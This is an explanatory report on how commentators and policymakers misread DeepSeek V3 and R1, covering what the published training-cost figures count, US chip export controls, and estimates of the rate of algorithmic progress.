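# How the public and policymakers misattribute the causes of sudden AI efficiency gains

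## What DeepSeek released and the explanations that followed

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It released DeepSeek-V3 on December 26, 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025. Both came close to the best American models on many standard tests, and DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million. Within days of R1's release, investors, journalists and politicians were arguing over how a little-known Chinese firm had built such capable models at such low cost. Their answers differed widely, and people used them to judge how many AI chips the world would need and whether US limits on chip sales to China were working.

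### A hedge fund's AI company

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 and that uses machine learning to trade. Such funds compete to place trades a few nanoseconds ahead of one another, so they spend heavily on speeding up their own data centers. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces much of DeepSeek's later skill to that habit. By mid-2022 High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the most advanced AI chips of the time, and had spent roughly $180 million on two data centers. Only four other companies in China, all big technology firms, had as many of the chips.

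Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. In an interview that May, published as 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said that its models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek entirely, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a longer interview with Liang. The headline of Ma's *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (2025) described a company that "began as a hobby". When V3 appeared, DeepSeek was young, but it was well funded and had experience running large numbers of chips.

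### Training, inference and compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the parameters through training. During training, the model reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and predicts the next one, and software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference every time somebody asks a question.

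Pretraining, the long first stage of training, produces a base model, which continues text well but does not yet reliably follow instructions or work through hard problems. In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model tries answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, making similar answers more likely. According to Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, developers mainly enlarged pretraining from 2020 to 2023. In 2024 they also began to use reinforcement learning to make models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and campaigns for strict chip controls, so his account is not neutral. He also has inside knowledge of what an American model costs, which most commentators lacked.

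Both stages use compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) or GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). GPU-hours are easy to price because companies rent chips by the hour, but a faster chip does more arithmetic in the same hour. A cluster of 2,048 chips running nonstop provides about 49,000 GPU-hours a day.

### V3 and R1

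The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster, and pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. DeepSeek (2024) called the model its "biggest leap forward yet" and let anyone download it.

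In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei accepted this for some important tasks but found Claude much better at others, such as real-world coding. He concluded that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a good deal lower cost. Part of that cost difference was therefore due to V3's later release.

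R1 added the reasoning stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes the method, which DeepSeek first tried on an experimental model, R1-Zero, built directly on V3's base model. R1-Zero produced 16 answers to each question, and simple rules scored them on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. Training then shifted the model toward answers that scored above their group's average. R1-Zero was given no examples of how to reason, yet its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. DeepSeek (2025) described the result as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed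 in September 2024.

The development of V3 and R1 overlapped more than their release dates suggest. R1 is built on V3's base model, but DeepSeek had already used an R1-series model to teach reasoning to the finished V3. Heim and Huang, two writers on AI policy, pointed out in the newsletter ChinaTalk that test results for a preview of R1 had been public since November.

V3 had drawn little attention outside the industry. R1 came out on the day of President Trump's second inauguration, and by January 27 DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on the news, a record one-day fall for a US company, according to Fortune (2025). IFP's *The H20 Problem*, from another Washington think tank, recalls that some American policymakers spoke of a "Sputnik moment". Amodei thought the attention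 had gone to the wrong model, because V3 contained the real engineering advances and R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He suspected that R1 caught on partly because it let users watch it reason. The public therefore learned of V3's cost figure in the week when it was excited about R1.

### Which chips China could buy

Almost every explanation of DeepSeek's success involves chips, because the United States restricts which ones Chinese companies may buy. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips. From August 26, 2022, it needed a license to sell its A100 or forthcoming H100 to China, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). A general rule followed on October 7, covering chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Link speed matters because the thousands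 of chips that train a model must constantly exchange results.

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by keeping the processing power and slowing the links between chips. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* puts the reduced speed at 400 gigabytes per second for both, while CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives 300 for the H800. US officials came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. On October 17, 2023, they dropped the link-speed test and rewrote the rule to cover the H800. The new rule was due to take effect in November, but the government applied it to Nvidia's chips at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20.

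| Chip | What it is | Sale to China up to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's leading AI chip until the H100 | Legal until August 2022, then banned |
| H100 | Its successor, of the Hopper generation | Never legal |
| H800 | An H100 with slower links, made for China | Legal for nearly seven months in 2023, banned from October 2023 |
| H20 | A cut-down H100 made for China, weaker at training but strong at inference | Legal from its launch after the October 2023 rule |

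A "banned" chip was one that required a license, and CSET expected the government to refuse most applications. NVIDIA (2025) told its investors that the H20 did not need a license until April 9, 2025. The rules covered new sales, so a Chinese company could keep using chips it already had. High-Flyer had its A100s before the first restriction. DeepSeek says it trained V3 entirely on H800s, which it could have bought legally for much of 2023.

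### The rival explanations

Some commentators argued in the first week that DeepSeek's results were fabricated. CSIS calls this "simply false", since researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of them. Five more serious explanations remain:

- The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance had been falling steeply for years, and V3 was roughly where the trend pointed. Amodei and CSIS both take this view, and both add that the surprise was to see a Chinese company get there first.
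- DeepSeek designed a better model and trained it more efficiently. This is the company's own explanation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.
- DeepSeek had far more compute than the headline figure implied. In the mild version it needed many more chips for the experiments behind V3, and in the strong version it secretly used banned ones.
- DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of American ones, a technique known as distillation. OpenAI said on January 29 that it was reviewing indications of this.
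- DeepSeek did less safety work than American developers and saved the expense. AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3*, an entry in an MIT register of AI systems, lists the company's safety policies as "Unknown", though DeepSeek did use a dataset of 106,000 prompts to train a safety scorer for R1.

All five explanations can be partly true. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's results to a mixture of well-chosen hardware, in-house expertise and many small improvements in software and training, rather than to a single breakthrough. It is useful to work out how much each cause explains, but this is harder than it looks.

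The explanations overlap. Better architecture is part of the trend, so anyone who credits both in full counts the same saving twice. The explanations also account for different things. A large stock of chips would help explain how DeepSeek could carry out years of trial and error, but it would not shorten the final run.

When several improvements reduce the compute a model needs, the percentage of the saving credited to each depends on the order in which they are counted. If one improvement halves the compute and another, independent of it, cuts it by a third, together they leave a third of the original amount. The halving accounts for 50 percentage points of the saving if it is counted first, but 33 if it is counted second. Researchers avoid this problem by giving each improvement a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. Here the multipliers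 are 2 and 1.5, and their product is 3 in either order.

### Three kinds of misattribution

Misattribution means giving a cause more or less credit for a gain than the evidence supports. In the case of DeepSeek, it took three distinct forms, and correcting each one requires different evidence.

The $5.576 million figure for V3 may be accurate, but it covers only the final training run, not the research that led up to it. People soon made the mistake of comparing it with much broader estimates of American spending. The policy analyst Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it was not fair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions spent by American firms.

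People can also credit the wrong cause, or give a real cause too much credit. The law professor Angela Zhang argued that China's efficiency gains were a direct response to American export restrictions. CSIS, which quotes her, agrees that the restrictions steered DeepSeek toward techniques suited to the H800's slow links, but notes that American companies were pursuing efficiency just as hard without such restrictions, and that High-Flyer was doing so before the controls existed. The University of Virginia gives the restrictions more weight, so the disagreement is about how much they contributed. CSIS also warns American policymakers against attributing the whole achievement to stolen technology and propaganda.

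Finally, someone can get the number and the cause right and still draw a conclusion that does not follow. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's fall, correctly says that Chinese engineers used limited computing resources more efficiently, but then suggests that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. Supporting that conclusion would require a comparison with what the same engineers would have built with all the chips they wanted, which V3 cannot provide. V3 is also weak evidence about the tighter controls, because DeepSeek trained it on a chip that the first version of the rules had allowed. Heim and Huang date the real restrictions only from October 2023. Chinese companies were still running data centers they had filled before then, and Heim and Huang argued that the test would come when those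 data centers needed upgrading or expansion.

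## What the training cost figures count and leave out

DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million for V3 in December 2024 and $294,000 for R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Each figure is the price of chip time for a few specific training runs. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for an H800.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
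|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

### From GPU-hours to dollars

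Pretraining makes up 96% of the GPU-hours in the V3 total. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours to train the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

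The $5.576 million is an estimate of what V3's training would have cost at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, not a sum that DeepSeek paid. The company mostly runs its own data centers, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a price between $1.50 and $3.00 for their own estimates of Chinese training costs. At those prices, V3 would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, so a different rental price within that range would not change the order of magnitude.

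In the same paragraph as the total, DeepSeek wrote that the costs exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train versions of a model with and without a feature to measure what it contributes. One such feature is V3's attention mechanism, which reduces the memory the model needs while it answers. Patel and colleagues write that a team took several months to develop it. DeepSeek had already used it in V2, released in May 2024. The total for V3 excludes both that development work and V2's training.

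The figure covers only chip time, so it also omits salaries and the cost of acquiring and labeling data. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, skeptics complained about both omissions and about the missing cost of failed runs. DeepSeek reports that it never had to restart V3's official run from an earlier point, so any failures happened before that run, in work that DeepSeek did not count.

### Checking the V3 figure

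Some people doubted even the narrow figure. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested it in early 2025 by working out how much arithmetic the model must have needed. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With 37 billion parameters in use, V3's pretraining required:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

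An H800 can perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for much of the training. Running at that speed for all of the reported GPU-hours, the chips could have done:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Dividing the first number by the second shows that the training run used about 23% of the chips' capacity. If DeepSeek had hidden most of its GPU-hours, this figure would be too high. For example, if the run had really taken four times as many hours, it would have used less than 6% of the chips' capacity.

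A rate of 23% is unremarkable. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining on H800s typically achieves 15% to 35%. At those rates, V3 would have taken between 1.7 and 4 million GPU-hours, or $3.4 million to $8 million at DeepSeek's price. Epoch AI even thought the run's high cost was what needed explaining. It attributed the low rate to the mixture-of-experts design, which greatly increases the traffic between chips.

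Outsiders can confirm some of the inputs. DeepSeek released the model, so anyone can count its parameters, as Epoch AI did using the published configuration file. The chip's speed is also public. But only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it trained the model on. Epoch AI accepted its figure of 14.8 trillion because other models of that size had used similar amounts.

The check cannot detect a false token count if DeepSeek adjusted the GPU-hours to match. Twice as many tokens would have needed twice the arithmetic and twice the hours, so the rate would still be 23%. The check therefore supports only DeepSeek's cost per token. But even doubling the token count would raise the total to only about $11 million.

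Other skeptics argued that V3 was too good for a model trained with so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and scored well below V3. Epoch AI attributes the difference to architectural improvements that Llama lacked, and possibly to better data, so V3's strong results are weak evidence that DeepSeek understated its compute.

### Checking the R1 figure

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 gave no training cost, and outsiders' guesses varied widely. Epoch AI estimated that training R1 cost about $1 million on top of the cost of training V3. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left the number out on purpose, because it would have shown that the company had more chips than it had disclosed.

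The updated *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature*, reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours (roughly 101,000 GPU-hours), then trained R1 on the same number of chips for about 80 hours (roughly 41,000 GPU-hours). Creating the example answers for R1 took another 5,000 GPU-hours.

Epoch AI's estimate was thus about three times too high, which is close given how little information was available, but two large errors had partly canceled out. Epoch AI did not know how many answers the model had produced at each step of reinforcement learning, so it used the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project: 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. DeepSeek had actually used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Over all of R1-Zero's training, the model produced about 100 times fewer answers than Epoch AI had assumed.

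Yet R1-Zero cost only about five times less than Epoch AI's $1 million estimate, so each answer took some 20 times more chip time than expected. Longer answers may be part of the reason, since Epoch AI had assumed 4,000 tokens and DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 and later 65,536. Chips running far below capacity would have to account for the rest. At 4,000 tokens an answer, Epoch AI's formula and DeepSeek's published settings imply that the chips ran at about 1% of capacity, and Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistically low. Understating GPU-hours would make this rate look higher, so the low result gives no reason to think that DeepSeek hid any.

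The *Nature* figures also count against the explanation that Patel and colleagues offered. Training R1 took a quarter as many chips as training V3 and about 5% as many GPU-hours, so DeepSeek would have had little to hide. Their suspicion could still be right if DeepSeek left out a great deal of work. Its cost table does omit the tests it ran before the main runs, when it tried its method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using A100 chips.

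Each cost figure also leaves out an earlier model that the training relied on. The $294,000 for R1 covers only what DeepSeek added to V3's base model, and the figure for V3 doesn't list a cost for the R1-series model that helped train V3. The two figures add up to about $5.9 million for the final runs behind R1.

### What the other layers cost

Before the final training run, a company tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu, who work at Epoch AI, estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute went into the final runs of released models. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For the final runs, Denain and Wu took estimates of how many calculations each run required and converted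 them into dollars.

| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The cost estimates have wide error margins. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Experiments also account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because they waste more chip time than final runs do through failed jobs and waiting. Even so, final runs took up less than a quarter of the compute budget at all three companies, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times larger than either of the others.

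If DeepSeek resembled these companies, its $5.9 million of final runs would imply $26 million to $61 million of research compute. This is only a rough guide. The true amount could be higher, because DeepSeek trained other models in the same period, including V2, or lower, because a company that follows others can skip experiments they have already done. Denain and Wu looked for this second effect and found that final runs took a larger share of compute at MiniMax, as expected, but not at Z.ai. Three companies are too few to show which pattern DeepSeek followed.

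Companies pay for staff as well as compute. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending in 2025, staff made up 15% of MiniMax's expenses and research compute 45%. At Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 59%. Combined with Denain and Wu's estimates, these shares suggest that final training runs made up only about a tenth of MiniMax's total spending, and a smaller share of Z.ai's.

Hardware is the easiest cost to count twice. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is based on a rental price, which normally includes a share of what the owner paid for the chip, the building and the electricity. The figure therefore already covers V3's use of the hardware, at least approximately, but not the hours when the chips stood idle or did other work. Patel and colleagues nevertheless list the cost of owning the chips among the things it leaves out.

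| Layer | DeepSeek | American laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Published: $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 more for R1 | Rarely published. Patel and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions; Denain and Wu put all of OpenAI's in 2024 at about $500 million |
| Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models | Unknown | About $4.5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, including the compute for artificial data, on Denain and Wu's estimate |
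| Data | Unknown, apart from $10,000 of chip time for R1's example answers | No separate figure |
| Staff | Unknown. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees in early 2025 | At Anthropic, at most $2.9 billion in 2025, a sum that includes every other expense except compute, on Epoch AI's estimate |
| Hardware | Purchases unpublished; the $2 rental price covers V3's and R1's share | Mostly inside the compute figures, where companies rent their chips |

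DeepSeek may later disclose the costs missing from its column. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026), the company is preparing for a possible stock market listing, and MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their costs when they listed.

The cost of a final run is still useful to know because it is roughly what another company would pay for the computation if it already had DeepSeek's data, code and settings. It excludes the cost of discovering those settings, which is much larger.

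### The wrong comparisons

Comparing the cost of V3's final training run with an American company's whole budget greatly exaggerates the gap. V3's run cost about 900 times less than the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. It cost about 90 times less than OpenAI's final runs alone, but those runs produced several models. The fairest comparison is with a single model of similar ability. V3 was about four times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet if Sonnet cost $20 million, and about nine times cheaper if it cost $50 million. Even that gap is partly due to V3's later release.

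The mismatch grows each year because AI companies' compute budgets keep rising, so V3 seems cheaper by comparison, although DeepSeek trained it in 2024 and its cost has not changed. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, a thousand times V3's figure, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But that amount covers three months of the whole company's work, including running Claude for customers who paid $11.6 billion in the same quarter. Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 was almost four times that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025.

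In September 2025, several outlets made a different mistake with the R1 figure, taking $294,000 to be the price of the whole model. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* presented it as the cost of training R1. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* set it against a 2024 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion, and concluded that DeepSeek had apparently disproved the forecast. ITPro was comparing the last 5% of one model's training with a prediction about much larger models that did not yet exist.

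Headlines were often more misleading than the articles beneath them. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave $300,000 as the cost of making the model, while the article explained that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model. One website ran a Reuters story as *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025), which presented the additional cost DeepSeek had disclosed as a correction to the earlier figure. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* correctly reported that the figure left out the much larger cost of V3.

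The looser reporting of January had come closer to the truth about R1. Many people then said that R1 had cost $6 million, though DeepSeek had published that figure for V3. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Gavin Baker called this wildly misleading because it left out the earlier research. He was right about the omission, but $6 million was almost exactly correct as a count of R1's final runs alone.

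Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division and competes with DeepSeek, similarly objected that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final round of training, a fraction of the total (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*). His description of the figure is correct, but the charge of exaggeration applies more to the people who repeated the figure than to DeepSeek, which had said from the start that it excluded other costs.

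Some corrections overstated V3's cost. The Decoder mentions estimates from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The low end is in line with what DeepSeek might have spent on research compute. The high end probably includes chip purchases. Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek has spent more than $500 million on chips over its history. But DeepSeek also used those chips to train other models and answer users' questions, and High-Flyer used them in its trading business. Counting their full price toward V3 would, by the same logic, mean counting it again for R1 and every later model.

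## How much cheaper AI was getting anyway

DeepSeek trained V3 several months after the American models it rivaled, and AI developers kept finding cheaper ways to train models during that time. Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. If compute needs were falling fast enough, that trend explains most of V3's low cost. But estimates of the normal rate differ so widely that V3 can look either remarkably cheap or slightly expensive for its time.

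### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If a test score that took 10²⁴ FLOP one year takes a quarter of that the next, the rate of progress is 4x a year. Few models get exactly the same score, and many developers keep secret how much compute they used. Researchers therefore either draw a line through the few models near a chosen score or fit a formula to a larger group.

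In an early study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, a 2026 paper on the economics of scaling, gives this as a halving of compute every 16 months, or an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the best-known estimate for language. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how large each was, how much text it had trained on and how well it predicted passages from standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. They started from an established formula for a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors:

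loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A larger model or more text reduces the loss, though never below E. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and token count for more every year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. They measured algorithmic progress by the growth rate that best fitted the data. By this measure, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with a range from 1.8x to 5.3x. The estimate covers only pretraining. Growth in compute contributed more to the models' improvement than algorithms did.

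A week after Nvidia's fall, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) used the rounded rate, a halving every eight months or 2.8x a year, to argue that DeepSeek's gains followed "predictable industry trends". RAND extended the rate over 12 years, which gives 18 halvings, or a 262,000-fold reduction. Over that long a period, compounding magnifies any uncertainty in the rate. A halving every 14 months would give a reduction of about 1,200-fold, and a halving every five months about 470 million-fold.

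### Later estimates

Newer estimates have widened the range. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) collects estimates with central figures from 3x to about 20x a year. His own best guess is now 10x, counting the training that follows pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

Both methods have weaknesses. Fitting a line through a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, a similarly capable model, and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two implies that efficiency improves 244 million-fold a year. The formula used by Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make their estimated growth rate as much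 as nine times too high.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a much lower figure of 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. It combines four estimates, giving priority to one of 3.2x a year, which tracks the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the figure that best matches V3's period. It analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separates the progress shared by all developers from the effects of compute, company and individual model. Reaching the same score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, took 7.5 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start. That is roughly 3.5x a year, measured between the midpoints of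 the first and last groups of models.

Policy writers use this literature in very different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its rate from a single 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x.

### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei argued that V3 was an expected point on a long-running curve, based on his guess of a rate of 4x a year. His team had published a figure of 1.68x in 2020, and he thought progress had sped up a good deal since. He wrote that leading AI companies often find improvements with a compute multiplier of about 1.2. Eight of those in a year would multiply to 4.3x, so a rate of 4x doesn't require a breakthrough.

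Amodei's calculation starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. With costs falling 4x a year, an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less to train. But Amodei thought V3 was about 2x worse than Sonnet on the scaling curve, which relates a model's training cost to its performance. This would mean that when Anthropic trained Sonnet, it could have trained a model as good as V3 for half as much. He multiplied the 4x by the 2x and considered it normal for a model like V3 to cost eight times less than Sonnet.

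Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", so the actual saving could be anywhere from about 3.6x, if Sonnet cost $20 million, to 9x, if it cost $50 million. Dividing the actual saving by the expected one gives the remainder, which is the part not explained by the trend or by V3's weaker performance. A remainder of 1 means V3 was exactly on trend, a higher one means some of the saving is still unexplained, and a lower one means V3 cost more than the trend predicted.

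| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Expected saving | Remainder, Sonnet at $20 million | Remainder, Sonnet at $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 3.4x | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 2.5x | Tadepalli | 5x | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 2.8x | Ho and colleagues, as rounded by RAND | 5.7x | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 4x | Amodei | 8x | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 10x | Epoch AI | 20x | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The table assumes a gap of one year and keeps Amodei's factor of 2 for performance. In the row for Ho and colleagues, assuming Sonnet cost $50 million, the ninefold saving is the product of 2.8x from a year of normal progress, 2x from V3's weaker performance and 1.6x from everything else. At Amodei's rate of progress, the first two factors explain almost all of the saving. At Epoch AI's rate, V3 looks more expensive than expected.

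Both assumptions favor Amodei's conclusion. Elsewhere in the same essay, he compares V3 with American models seven to ten months older, not a full year. With that gap, his rate gives an expected saving of 4.5x to 6.3x, and the remainder for a $50 million Sonnet rises from 1.1 to between 1.4 and 2. The factor of 2 is also his own judgment. He called it generous to V3, but V3 performed about as well as Sonnet in DeepSeek's tests. Accepting those results means dropping the factor, which doubles every remainder in the table. The comparison also uses dollars to measure compute, although the two companies may have paid different prices for it.

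Amodei was a competitor defending chip controls, so he had reasons to want V3 to look ordinary, and outsiders cannot check what Sonnet cost. His rate is easier to check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that it nearly matches the rate from Ho and colleagues and a rate of about 3x a year derived from the prices of openly available models. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Ho's rate describes pretraining compute, the 3x rate describes the price of running models, and Amodei's is an executive's guess.

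Even the largest remainder in the table would not make V3 exceptional. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a major developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If that spread is symmetrical, about one model in ten is more than six times as efficient as its developer's typical model. The spread may be narrower among large general-purpose models like V3. DeepSeek as a company was about 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft, which had the highest figure they highlight, was about 60 times as efficient.

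People also noticed V3 because it was unusually cheap for its ability, so an average rate may be the wrong standard for it. Compute use falls much faster for record-setting models than for typical ones. Among major developers, the compute used by the smallest model to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period Mertens and colleagues studied, compared with 7.5-fold for shared progress.

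### Gains that depend on scale

A deeper objection to Amodei's calculation is that algorithmic progress may not have a single yearly rate. The rate from Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. The figures here come from their revision of the numbers they first published in November 2025.

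Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments on a small language model, replacing modern components with older ones and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a 2x difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move away from an older type of network, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for less than 100x.

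Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by comparing networks at different sizes. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. The Transformer, which can process all the tokens in a passage at once during training, then replaced them. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one that took more compute for both.

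Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP. At that scale, switching to Transformers increased efficiency 352x. Another 3.7x came from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more text. Everything else they counted contributed 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, where the order of counting makes no difference, the Transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total.

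The estimate extrapolates from experiments that took a few hours each to models that used many thousands of times more compute. Changing the difference in slope between the two curves by a quarter moves the total to as little as 485x or as much as 35,860x, even when the curves stay fixed at a point within the experimental range. Epoch AI, discussing the first version, called the extrapolation heroic and noted that the team had not tested better data experimentally. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, which may exaggerate the gap.

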